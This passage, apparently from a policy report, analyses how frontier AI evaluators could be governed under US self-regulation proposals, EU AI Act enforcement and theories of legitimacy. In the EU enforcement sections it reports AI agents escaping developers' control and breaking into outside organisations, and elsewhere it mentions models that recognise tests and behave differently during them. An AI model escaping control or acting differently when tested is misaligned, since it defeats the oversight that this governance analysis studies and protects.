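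In the hypothetical case of the model that can attack hospitals, the SRO's examiner defeats the safeguards a week before release. Under the reasoning in *Alpine*, the developer could argue that the SRO's refusal can't take effect until the supervisor has reviewed it. If the developer may release the model during the review, the review is nearly useless, because the model may do its damage before anyone decides. If the developer has to wait, a private body has delayed the product before the supervisor has reviewed its decision. The best solution is probably for the supervisor to issue a short provisional order based on the examiner's evidence. The FRONTIER Act gives the Secretary of Commerce such a power, and since only an official can use it, the private nondelegation doctrine wouldn't prevent its use.

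### One SRO or several

The Cato Institute argues that these constitutional limits undermine the reason for having a private regulator. A body that the government supervises loosely exercises public power without being accountable to the public, but close supervision adds the approvals, appeals and delays that private regulation was supposed to avoid. The institute cites the steady growth of the SEC's control over private regulators as an example.

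Its solution is to set up several private evaluation bodies, each under an agency with existing expertise in its field. A body for cyber risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. These bodies would write standards, run tests and perform audits. The agency would either make any decision to compel disclosure, punish a developer or stop a release, or promptly review the body's decision before it took effect. CAISI, the government's existing evaluator, would decide which models count as frontier models and set minimum testing standards for all the bodies.

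The claim about speed is only partly right, because updating a test or conducting an audit doesn't always require advance approval, and supervision can be quick when it does. Under FCC rules, the quarterly charge in *Consumers' Research* counts as approved if the commission takes no action within 14 days of publishing it, and the Supreme Court still found that the FCC was in control. But that charge came from arithmetic, and judges might be less willing to accept silence as approval of a disputed safety judgement.

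Splitting up the SRO would also help its constitutionality less than the institute suggests. A court would consider the body's power over developers, so a small cyber body that could block a release would need as much supervision as a large general body with the same power. Most of the constitutional benefit comes from leaving coercive decisions to government officials, which Congress could do with a single SRO.

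The choice between one body and several therefore depends mainly on practical questions. Several bodies could develop deeper expertise and try different methods, and a lax one would stand out against the others. They could also spare specialised models from irrelevant standards. But a frontier model can have dangerous abilities in both biology and hacking, so its developer would have to open the same system to several examiners, each a possible target for spies. The bodies would also compete for the few people who can do this work. The institute admits that developers might look for the most lenient body, which Thomas's compulsory membership of one SRO would prevent.

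Loss of control is even harder to fit into the scheme. The institute names it among the main risks but doesn't say which agency would supervise a body that tests for it, and no existing agency specialises in AI systems that escape their developers' control. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, they used hacking skills, but the failure began with OpenAI's weak restrictions on them. A body that specialises in cybersecurity might have tested the models' hacking skills and missed the weak restrictions.

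A single SRO therefore seems better for the few most capable models, and specialised bodies for narrower ones. In either case, the supervisor would need enough experts of its own to repeat a disputed test within days. Otherwise, when a private body decided to block a release, the supervisor would have to approve the decision without checking it, or make the developer wait while it looked for someone who could.

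## How European Union law divides the power to evaluate and certify

European Union law already gives a public supervisor the power to repeat a disputed test. Under the AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, the European Commission (the EU's executive) supervises general-purpose AI models. It acts through its AI Office, which is part of a Commission department and not a separate agency, so the office's decisions are legally the Commission's own.

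The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, secure them against attackers and report serious incidents. Scientists and interest groups can advise the Commission about these models but can't make binding decisions. Private firms have more power over "high-risk" AI systems, such as the software in many medical devices, because some of these systems need a certificate from such a firm before anyone may sell them.

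### Advisers without a vote

On 1 June 2026 the European Commission appointed 60 experts to a scientific panel for two-year terms (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Members must be independent of every AI provider. At least 80 per cent must come from the EU and a few associated countries (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*).

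The panel's main power is to issue a "qualified alert", a formal warning that a model may pose a systemic risk across the EU. An alert gives the AI Office grounds to evaluate the model but doesn't oblige it to act. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on alerts during the year before its own enforcement powers began. The Commission appointed the panel only two months before those powers began.

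The advisory forum is the body that represents stakeholders. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA, 2026) reports that the forum's 174 appointed members came from more than 700 applicants in civil society, academia and industry. FRA has a permanent seat, as do the EU's cybersecurity agency and three European standards bodies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the members elected two co-chairs in November, one for commercial and one for non-commercial interests.

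ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) counts 36 members from registered non-profits, about a fifth of the total, although the Act requires balanced representation. ECNL, a legal non-profit with a member on the forum, also complains that the Commission took nine months to choose members after applications closed. The forum therefore missed the debates on important guidelines and amendments in the first half of 2026. Its members, like the patient representatives on Germany's G-BA, can speak but cannot vote on important decisions.

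### An evaluation under Article 92

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the developer's answers to a formal request aren't enough to show whether the developer complies with the Act, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the panel. It must first consult the AI Board, on which each member state has a representative, but it doesn't need the board's consent.

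The Commission then tells the developer what access to provide and by when. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to demand source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model and every level of access the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company can't watch what the evaluators try. The Commission can therefore legally require the "employee level" access that OpenAI promised but Transluce didn't get.

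The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. It normally selects them through an open call, but it can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

This rule could exclude some of the best-qualified people. For example, the Commission might doubt the independence of the four evaluators under contract with OpenAI, even if the model came from another company. A strict reading would limit the Commission to academics, its own staff and firms that have never worked inside a frontier developer.

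If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can order the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission can also punish a developer for refusing access. Before imposing a fine, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

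In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears at first sight to have broken the Act. A developer could challenge this power because the Commission wrote the regulation itself, and neither of the two provisions it cites as its authority obviously covers an emergency ban. Those provisions concern the arrangements for evaluations and the procedure for fines.

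The developer normally has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul a Commission decision, and can appeal the court's ruling to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. On technical questions, they usually check whether the Commission got its facts right, gave adequate reasons and avoided obvious errors, but they don't redo the assessment. An order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

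Challenging a refusal to act is much harder. Private parties can generally sue only over decisions that are addressed to them or that concern them directly and individually. An evaluator whose warning the AI Office ignored would probably fail that test, as would a hospital that feared an attack.

### The code of practice and who influenced it

The Act's duties are broad, and a code of practice supplies the details. The AI Office started drafting it in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, academics, rights holders and civil society groups. They joined four working groups chaired by 13 independent experts, who wrote the text. After three drafts and several rounds of comments, the code appeared on 10 July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk.

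Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta refused in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Until European standards replace the code, signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The Commission takes commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, but the code doesn't protect a signatory that breaks the law. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance another way.

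The Act requires developers of very capable models to test them, but lets them do it internally. The commitment to use independent evaluators comes from the code, which makes exceptions, for example when a developer has looked for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. A developer that hasn't signed the code could argue that its own tests are enough. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, went further than the Act's text when she told reporters that it obliges these developers to have external experts test their models, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

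Critics objected to both the drafting process and the text. In April 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued that the largest developers had privileged access because they attended dedicated workshops with the chairs, while other participants had far fewer chances to speak. Rights groups complained that the third draft had moved large-scale discrimination from the list of risks every signatory must assess to an optional list.

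The chairs had a good reason to meet the developers separately, since only the developers knew how their testing worked and would have to follow the code. But a civil society group that submits written comments can't answer what a company says in a closed workshop. The developers didn't get everything they wanted, and Meta said it refused to sign because the code went beyond the Act. Nobody outside the drafting team can say with much confidence which changes came from lobbying and which from better arguments.

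### Formal questions since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers. One set of requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

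The requests soon became linked to the summer's break-ins, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's models got into three outside organisations. According to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. On 6 November the Commission sent the two companies further questions about how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. ECO reports that Virkkunen admitted her officials had learned of some incidents from the press, although the Act requires developers to report serious ones.

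Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. So four months after its powers began, the Commission had not gone beyond requesting information from either company, and it had not announced an Article 92 evaluation of any model.

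The companies have a serious legal objection, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepted that the rules don't apply during testing but argued that they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The exemption doesn't mention escapes, so a court might disagree. The Commission's case would be stronger if the model was already on sale in Europe when the developer tested it, because the duty to assess its risks would already have applied.

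The AI Office may also lack the staff to use its powers often. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 staff work on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission is building its own secure environments for testing models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until they are ready, it depends heavily on what developers tell it. Pour Demain and other groups made the same point in an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk describes.

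### Private certificates for high-risk systems

A product built with a frontier model may be a high-risk system, although the model itself is not. For example, a product that uses a model to read X-rays may be a medical device that needs a certificate from a notified body. Notified bodies are testing and certification organisations, mostly private companies, that a member state has approved.

A national authority checks a candidate body's competence, independence and insurance, then notifies the Commission and the other member states, which can object. Once approved, the body examines a manufacturer's technical documents and quality controls. If they meet the requirements, it issues a certificate, and the manufacturer can put the CE mark on the product and sell it throughout the EU. This is in effect a licensing system, like the one the FRONTIER Act proposes for verifiers in the United States.

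The certificate has legal effect because legislation makes it a condition of sale and obliges every member state to accept it, wherever the notified body that issued it is based. The notified body can later withdraw it, and national authorities can order a certified product off the market if it turns out to be dangerous.

Notified bodies will check only some high-risk AI systems, mainly products that already needed an outside check under other EU laws and some biometric systems. Providers of employers' recruitment software and safety components for the electricity supply, which are also high-risk, assess their systems internally. The rules for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Most of these rules were due to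 apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July.

### Private bodies with public duties

EU courts have dealt with private certifiers and standard-setters mainly by attaching public duties to their work. In *Fra.bo* (2012), an Italian manufacturer of copper pipe fittings lost its certificate from a private German association because it hadn't supplied a positive result on a new 3,000-hour test. The Court of Justice ruled that the rules on free movement of goods applied to the association, even though it was a private body, because German law presumed that certified fittings were lawful and customers bought almost no others. A private AI certifier in the same position could not impose a test that needlessly kept out foreign products.

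*Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017) concerned what a certifier owes the people its certificate is meant to protect. A French company, PIP, had filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, the notified body for PIP's quality system, announced its inspections in advance and never discovered the industrial silicone. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, had her implants removed and sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000.

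The Court held that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test the devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if it has evidence that a device may not comply, it must take all the steps necessary to find out. National law decides whether patients can claim damages when the body fails in this duty, so patients with the same implants and certifier can have different rights in different countries. Schmitt lost in Germany, while a Paris appeal court held in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent towards other women with PIP implants.

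In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court held that it could interpret a standard written by CEN, a private European standards body, because the standard was part of EU law. The builder of a Dublin youth centre had blamed cracked floors on a supplier's crushed stone, and the dispute turned partly on that standard. The Commission had requested the standard, supervised the work and published a reference to it in the EU's official journal, which gave products that met it a presumption of conformity. In 2024 the Court held that people are entitled to free access to such standards. CEN and its sister body for electrical standards are now writing standards for the AI Act, so the same reasoning should apply to their work.

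In these cases the Court examined the legal and market effects of private bodies' decisions. It did not decide in any of them how much power the EU may give such bodies.

### The *Meroni* limit on delegation

The leading case on that question is *Meroni* (1958). The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private-law bodies run a fund that subsidised imported scrap metal. The two bodies worked out what each steelmaker had to pay. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged its bill and won.

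The Court accepted that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive tasks if it supervised them strictly. It could not delegate wide discretion to make economic policy, because the delegate's choices would replace those of the institution the treaty had made responsible. The private bodies also had to meet the same duties as the High Authority, such as giving reasons. The rule resembles the American private nondelegation doctrine, but it protects the balance of powers among the EU's institutions.

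For decades, lawyers read *Meroni* as a serious obstacle to giving EU agencies real power. The Court relaxed it in 2014, in a case about short selling, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. An EU regulation let the European Securities and Markets Authority ban the practice in an emergency, and the United Kingdom argued that this gave the agency too much discretion. The Court upheld the power because the regulation set out detailed conditions, required consultation, made any ban temporary and let courts review the agency's decisions. It also stressed that the agency was a public body created by the EU legislature, unlike the private bodies in *Meroni*.

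The EU could therefore probably create an agency to block dangerous AI models, as long as the law stated precisely when the agency could act. Giving the same power to a private self-regulatory organisation would be much more likely to breach *Meroni*, particularly if the organisation had to weigh a model's benefits against the risk of catastrophe. The AI Act avoids this problem for general-purpose models because outside experts test and advise while the Commission decides. Notified bodies are easier to defend than a private regulator because member states appoint them and they apply requirements that others have written. They are harder to defend where those requirements are vague, as the AI Act's often are until the standards are ready.

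### The finding in Brussels

Suppose the developer in the hypothetical case has signed the code and plans to release its model in Europe in a week. The evaluator who got past both safeguards can send the result to the AI Office if the confidentiality terms in its contract allow it. The evaluator can also alert the scientific panel, which could then judge whether an ordinary attacker could use the same methods.

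A full evaluation would take too long, because the AI Office would have to consult the Board, issue a decision on access and perhaps appoint experts before anyone repeated the test. It could, however, send questions the same day about the developer's commitments under the code. The developer has promised to proceed only if it judges the model's risks acceptable, and to send the AI Office a report explaining why. But the developer sets the criteria for that judgement, so it could call the risks acceptable and promise the better filter within a month.

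Only an interim order could stop the release in time. The developer would reply that it can't have broken rules that apply only once the model is on the market. The Commission could best answer that the duty to reduce systemic risk applies from the first day of sale, so the Commission can prepare the order now and issue it on release. The rival's plans would make little difference, because the Act places the duty on each developer separately.

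Notified bodies would not help. One might later certify a hospital's diagnostic software that runs on the model, but it would check whether the software is safe for patients, not whether someone could use the model to attack another hospital.

A successful order would keep the model off the European market, but the Commission can't stop the developer from releasing it in the United States on schedule. An attacker there could still use it against a hospital in Munich.

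## What would make an evaluation body's authority legitimate

The patients in that Munich hospital have no vote over the American officials who could delay the release. Their decision may be lawful, but the patients could still ask why they should accept it. Political theorists have worked out several answers to this question for elected governments, the European Union, world trade rules and timber labels. Applied to AI evaluation, these answers differ most on who should decide how much catastrophic risk is acceptable.

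### Participation, results and procedure

*Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf, 1998) gives two reasons why people should obey a collective decision they dislike. One is that the decision came from the people it binds (input legitimacy). The other is that it serves their common interest by solving a problem that individuals, markets and voluntary cooperation can't solve (output legitimacy). Output legitimacy also requires protections, such as courts and individual rights, against officials who serve themselves and majorities that abuse minorities.

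Evaluators such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute can mainly claim output legitimacy, since nobody elected them and their value lies in their expertise. That claim is hard to verify because, when no catastrophe follows a test, the test may have prevented one or there may have been nothing to prevent. Companies' public responses to findings are easier to observe, and the evidence is discouraging. For most of the serious findings that the Belfer Center's study reviewed, no company publicly credited the finding with prompting a proportionate fix. An evaluator can do excellent work and still have little output in Scharpf's sense if developers ignore its findings.

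A council could have more input legitimacy, depending on how it votes. Scharpf notes that a rule requiring the widest possible agreement has excellent input legitimacy but may prevent any effective solution. An AI council that needed every group's consent would probably deadlock in the week before a disputed release. Majority voting avoids this, but Scharpf argues that a minority has good reason to accept defeat only if it can trust the majority to consider its welfare. Citizens of one country often have that trust, but it is much less clear that developers, hospitals and campaign groups on the same board would.

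Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2010) added a third kind, throughput legitimacy, which concerns what happens between input and output. A process has it if it works efficiently, lets people see how officials reach decisions and hold them responsible, and gives organised groups a hearing. In 2010 Schmidt hoped the three kinds could strengthen one another, but her 2013 version was more cautious. She suggested that good results can make up for weak participation, and strong participation for poor results, but that good procedure makes up for neither. She also suggested that biased or incompetent procedure damages confidence in everything else.

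If that is right, conflict-of-interest rules and published methods can keep an AI evaluator from losing authority but can't give it much authority to begin with. Schmidt drew the idea from theory and EU cases, and did not test it on small technical bodies. A laboratory that publishes careful tests may well earn more trust through its procedures than a large political institution can, because outsiders can often judge the results only by checking the procedures.

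### A minimum standard for bodies that nobody elected

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) proposes a standard of legitimacy for organisations such as the World Trade Organization, which make rules across borders without a worldwide electorate. A legitimate institution gives people a reason to follow its rules, or at least not to interfere, even when they disagree with a particular rule. The standard is deliberately lower than justice, because people disagree about what justice requires and would have few working institutions if they supported only perfectly just ones.

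The two authors don't think the consent of governments is enough to make an institution legitimate. Many governments abuse their citizens and can't consent on their behalf, and a weak country may join a body because staying out would harm it too much. They presume that an institution needs the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights. It should also meet three criteria, and the more fully it meets them, the stronger its claim to legitimacy.

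1. Minimal moral acceptability: the institution doesn't persist in violating basic human rights, such as the right to physical security.
2. Comparative benefit: it does the job that justifies its existence, and no feasible alternative would do it much better.
3. Integrity: its conduct broadly matches its own procedures and goals.

Outsiders often can't check these things, so Buchanan and Keohane want the institution to publish usable information, justify its most consequential decisions and let critics challenge even the standards used to judge it. They would presume the institution illegitimate if it persistently withheld that information.

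For an AI evaluator, the second criterion depends on the realistic alternative. In 2026 a voluntary assessment only has to improve on developers testing their own models, which is a low standard. If Congress could realistically pass a law guaranteeing evaluators access, the same assessment would compare poorly. The third criterion rules out an evaluator like TRUSTe, the privacy certifier that skipped the annual checks it had promised. It also favours publishing what access the developer refused, a practice Transluce has adopted.

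An evaluation body's legitimacy also depends on whom it is accountable to. Buchanan and Keohane give the example of the World Bank, which has long answered to its largest donors and therefore has to serve their interests. An evaluator that answers mainly to the developer whose model it tests has the same problem.

Public justification is harder in AI than in trade because a full account of how an evaluator got past a safeguard would help attackers do the same. The evaluator could publish how much skill and time the attack took and what it made possible, and give the method only to officials and the developer. Outsiders would then understand the reasoning but would have to trust someone else to confirm the facts.

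The main objection to this standard is that an institution can meet it without giving the people it affects any say. Buchanan and Keohane accept this for global bodies because there is no worldwide public that could govern them democratically. That reason doesn't apply to a national AI body, since its country already has voters and a legislature.

### Private authority without a state

Some private bodies have gained considerable authority without either. Steven Bernstein and Benjamin Cashore studied them in a 2007 article reprinted in the Munk School of Global Affairs' *Munk Monitor* (2011), using more than 230 interviews and 21 country studies, mostly about forestry. Their main example is the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber from well-managed forests. No government gave it power over loggers, but its rules matter because buyers along the supply chain ask for certified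 wood.

Bernstein and Cashore define political legitimacy as a community's acceptance of shared rule as appropriate and justified, and describe three phases through which a scheme gains it. In the first, companies join largely because it benefits them. In the second, the scheme builds wider support. In the third, members treat its rules as the proper way to behave and stop calculating whether to leave. No scheme had fully reached the third phase when they wrote, and they proposed these phases as a framework but did not test it.

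AI evaluators are in the first phase. They also get less help from the market than timber certifiers do, because a retailer can replace an uncertified sawmill more easily than a business can replace one of a handful of frontier models. Cloud providers, insurers and government buyers might apply the pressure that timber retailers do. But attackers can use a model to harm people who aren't its developer's customers, so customers may not demand much protection for them.

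Bernstein (2011) argues in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance* that what counts as legitimate also depends on whose acceptance a body needs and on the wider norms of the time. In a 2008 article on fields with several regulators, Julia Black, a British scholar of regulation, concluded that a regulator's audiences may want incompatible things, so the same act can win over one and lose another.

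An AI evaluator faces conflicting demands over almost every report. Developers want it to protect their secrets, while researchers want enough detail to repeat its tests. Security officials may want it to publish nothing. Campaigners may distrust it for working inside a developer, even though it can't see the most important evidence from outside.

Black's account explains the conflict but doesn't rank the audiences. If legitimacy depended only on acceptance, an evaluator could gain it by being lenient with the developers whose cooperation it needs most. A normative theory has to settle whose objections count, and those of people who would bear a serious risk should surely count for more than those of a company that dislikes a delay.

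### Six arrangements on one scale

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, turns several normative theories into six questions and puts them to six arrangements.

- Legitimacy: does the arrangement give public reasons that the people it binds could reasonably accept?
- Accountability: can an independent forum see what happened, demand an explanation and impose consequences?
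- Corrigibility: can outsiders correct or stop the AI system?
- Non-domination: can affected people effectively contest decisions?
- Subsidiarity: does each decision rest with the lowest level of government that can handle it?
- Resilience: can the arrangement survive the failure of one of its parts?

Rost answered all 36 questions himself on a four-level scale from strong to failing. He chose cases that differ in the level of government, the field and the power of the AI. He included the nuclear inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) because people often propose them as a model for AI.

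| Question | Sentencing software in US courts | FDA rules for medical AI | EU AI Act | IAEA inspections | UK AI Security Institute | Developers' voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Failing |
| Accountability | Strained | Strong | Strained | Strong | Adequate | Failing |
| Corrigibility | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained | Failing | Strained |
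| Non-domination | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Strained | Strained | Failing |
| Subsidiarity | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained |
| Resilience | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Strained | Failing |

Rost concludes that legitimacy and non-domination are under the most consistent strain, and suggests this is because both require people to understand what the AI system is doing, which becomes harder as systems become more capable. A regulator with the legal power to switch a system off can use that power without understanding the system.

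The ratings give this conclusion only modest support. Legitimacy is strained or failing in four of the six cases, while accountability, corrigibility and resilience are strained or failing in three each, so a single changed rating would be enough to erase the difference. Rost acknowledges that another analyst might rate some cases differently and names three borderline ratings. He also acknowledges that he can't separate the effects of the AI's power from those of the institution's quality, because the weakest institutions in his sample oversee the most capable models. He runs an institute that studies this subject, so ratings by independent analysts would be especially useful.

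Some ratings are also debatable. The UK institute is rated as failing on corrigibility because it can't make a developer change or withhold a model. The voluntary commitments are rated slightly higher because developers can correct their own models, although no outsider can compel them to. Since both arrangements concern much the same companies, the difference seems to come from what Rost counted as part of each case. The ratings describe early 2026, before the European Commission's enforcement powers began and before OpenAI gave four evaluators access.

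The paper makes a more durable point about the limits of transparency. If a company hides how its sentencing software works, a court can order the company to disclose the method, which any statistician can then check. Disclosure helps much less if a model recognises a test and behaves differently during it. IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges, but an AI evaluator can show only that a model has a capability, never that it lacks one. An evaluator may therefore publish honest reasons for approving a model and still be wrong. It should at least report what it did to check whether the model recognised the test.

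### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Even a perfect test would not settle whether a model should be released. Suppose evaluators establish that a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of enabling an attack that kills 2,000 people, and that it will help doctors save 50 lives. The expected deaths from an attack are two (2,000 divided by 1,000), fewer than the 50 lives saved, so a rule that compares averages allows the release. A rule that forbids releasing any model with more than a one-in-10,000 chance of causing mass deaths blocks it. The two rules use the same measurements but differ on whether a benefit to some people can justify a small chance of disaster for others who never agreed to it.

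Somebody also has to decide whether the limit applies to each model or to all models together, because a risk that may be tolerable for one model adds up across many. If five developers each released a model every two months, roughly the pace that Kalkar and colleagues report, there would be 30 releases a year. If each model had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 3 per cent a year and 26 per cent over ten years. A verifier who assesses a single developer has no reason to calculate this combined risk.

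The legislature has the best claim to set the limit, because voters choose its members and can replace them. But it might avoid setting one. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would leave the judgement to private verifiers.

Legislators sometimes set a limit themselves, and it can become outdated. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose. Chemists later learned to detect minute traces, so the ban began to apply to negligible risks. In 1996, 38 years after the ban, Congress replaced it for pesticide residues with a standard of "reasonable certainty of no harm". AI developers and the public would need a correction much sooner.

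For some medical AI, the FDA approves in advance the kinds of changes a manufacturer may make, and reviews the device again only if a change falls outside those kinds. Rost considers this the most transferable idea in his sample. A legislature could similarly set the acceptable level of risk and let an agency update the tests within stated limits.

A representative council could revise the limit more often and hear from people who would gain or lose. But its members might also bargain over the limit. Developers might accept a seat for labour or more money for safety research in return for a looser limit, and people not represented on the council would bear the extra risk. The American fishery councils avoid the worst of this because they can't bargain over the scientific ceiling on catches, which serves a goal that Congress chose. The German Constitutional Court's doubts about the G-BA's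 power over outsiders also weigh against letting a council set the limit. A council is therefore better suited to questions within the limit, such as whether hospitals should get a dangerous model before the public does.

The third possibility is that experts choose the limit and defend it in public. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did roughly this in 1986. Its safety goals state that a person living near a plant should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident no greater than 0.1 per cent of the risk that Americans generally face from other accidents. Anyone can understand this comparison and argue with it, which is an advantage over a limit hidden in a technical manual.

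But nuclear engineering can't explain why the right figure is 0.1 per cent and not 1 per cent. Rost cites the political theorist Robert Dahl, who argued that democratic decisions have an authority that doesn't come from superior knowledge. The nuclear commissioners also had statutory authority, and the president had appointed them with the Senate's consent. They could draw on failure records for pumps and valves, whereas AI evaluators have very little experience for estimating the chance of a catastrophe. A precise limit for AI could therefore give a false impression of control.

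On balance, the legislature should set the limit, experts should turn it into tests and explain how they did so, and a council should advise on both. If legislators can't defend a probability as the limit, they could instead describe what must not happen. For example, a statute could forbid the release of a model while a known method would let someone without specialist training use it to shut down a hospital. Voters can understand that rule, and evaluators can test models against it. It would also settle the argument in the hypothetical case over whether an ordinary attacker could use the evaluator's methods, because the statute would define the attacker.

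### Who gets a seat

The founders of a multi-stakeholder body first have to define its groups, and the definitions can decide the votes. If "industry" means companies with an interest in AI, its seats might all go to developers, or some might go to hospitals and power companies, which have more to fear from an attack. "Civil society" could mean a privacy group, a children's charity or an organisation worried about human extinction. These organisations want different things from an evaluator, and one seat can't represent them all.

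The Forest Stewardship Council divides its members into economic, social and environmental chambers, each with a third of the votes, so a hundred timber companies can't outvote ten environmental groups just by joining. Within each chamber, votes are split equally between members from richer countries and members from poorer ones. Even so, a small forest community still has fewer lawyers and less time than a large company.

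Council members also differ in how much information they have. On an AI council, developers would know how their models behaved in training, and other members would depend on what the developers disclosed. For a similar reason, patient representatives on the G-BA asked for practical support before a vote. For a civil-society seat to matter, an AI council would need to pay the member, provide technical staff and give that staff the same access to evidence as the developers' staff.

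The general public is harder to represent than any organised group. Organisations can elect members, as they do for Brazil's CGI.br, but most people don't belong to one concerned with AI. Members of the public could instead be chosen at random. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens and a chair heard evidence on abortion and recommended changing the constitution. Voters approved the change in a referendum the following year. A similar assembly could recommend a limit on AI risk to a legislature. But it couldn't rule on a model a week before its release, and nobody would have authorised its members to decide for everyone else.

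An evaluation body's authority is hardest to justify to people abroad. Scharpf describes how the German central bank's interest rates could raise unemployment in France, where nobody had a vote on them. Buchanan and Keohane add that democratic governments answer to their own people and tend to disregard the legitimate interests of foreigners. An American body that approves a model would likewise affect patients in Munich who have no vote on its decisions.

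A global body might include them, but *Multistakeholderism Filling the Global Governance Gap* (2019) notes that such bodies often sideline states and face problems over money, cultural differences, sovereignty and accountability. A German campaign group on a global board would have no mandate from German voters. For urgent security findings, Germany's cybersecurity agency would probably be a better representative, because it answers to an elected government and can warn hospitals. A national evaluator could also be required to consider harm abroad and publish its reasoning. This would give the people affected less influence than a vote, but it would be much easier to arrange.

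### What multi-stakeholder bodies have achieved

*Not Fit-for-Purpose*, published in 2020, reviewed 40 international initiatives that set standards for companies, such as the Forest Stewardship Council. It was produced by MSI Integrity, a non-profit that studied multi-stakeholder bodies for about a decade. The review concluded that the initiatives were useful for dialogue and building trust but had not been effective at holding companies to account, detecting abuses or getting remedies for victims. They also rarely gave the people at risk a real part in governance.

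The review mostly compared the initiatives' designs and the available evidence of their results. It couldn't show what would have happened without the initiatives, and in many of the countries the alternative was a government that enforced very little. Supporters can also fairly object that many initiatives never promised to replace the law. This weakens the case for abolishing the initiatives, but it makes the warning for AI stronger because some people do propose private evaluation as a substitute for regulation.

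A better-designed study of attitudes covers ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names. Hortense Jongen and Jan Aart Scholte interviewed 467 people involved in its work and published the results in 2021 and 2022. Average confidence in ICANN was fairly high. Many respondents thought influence within it was unequal and that this was a problem, but those who saw more inequality did not generally have much less confidence in the organisation.

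Interviews with ICANN participants suggest that a body can keep its participants' acceptance without giving them equal influence. The inequality may still do harm. The people interviewed had chosen to take part, so the study is weak evidence about people who had given up on ICANN or never heard of it. ICANN also runs a system that most users find reliable. People would probably be less patient with an AI body that makes disputed decisions about mass casualties.

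Polls cover a wider public but ask simpler questions. In a 2025 Gallup survey of more than 3,000 American adults, 72 per cent wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety, more than chose the government or the companies themselves. The result favours outside evaluation, but the phrase "independent experts" sounds appealing and leaves out who funds the experts, what contracts they hold and what mistakes they have made. Respondents may have imagined university scientists and might answer differently about a firm hired by a developer.

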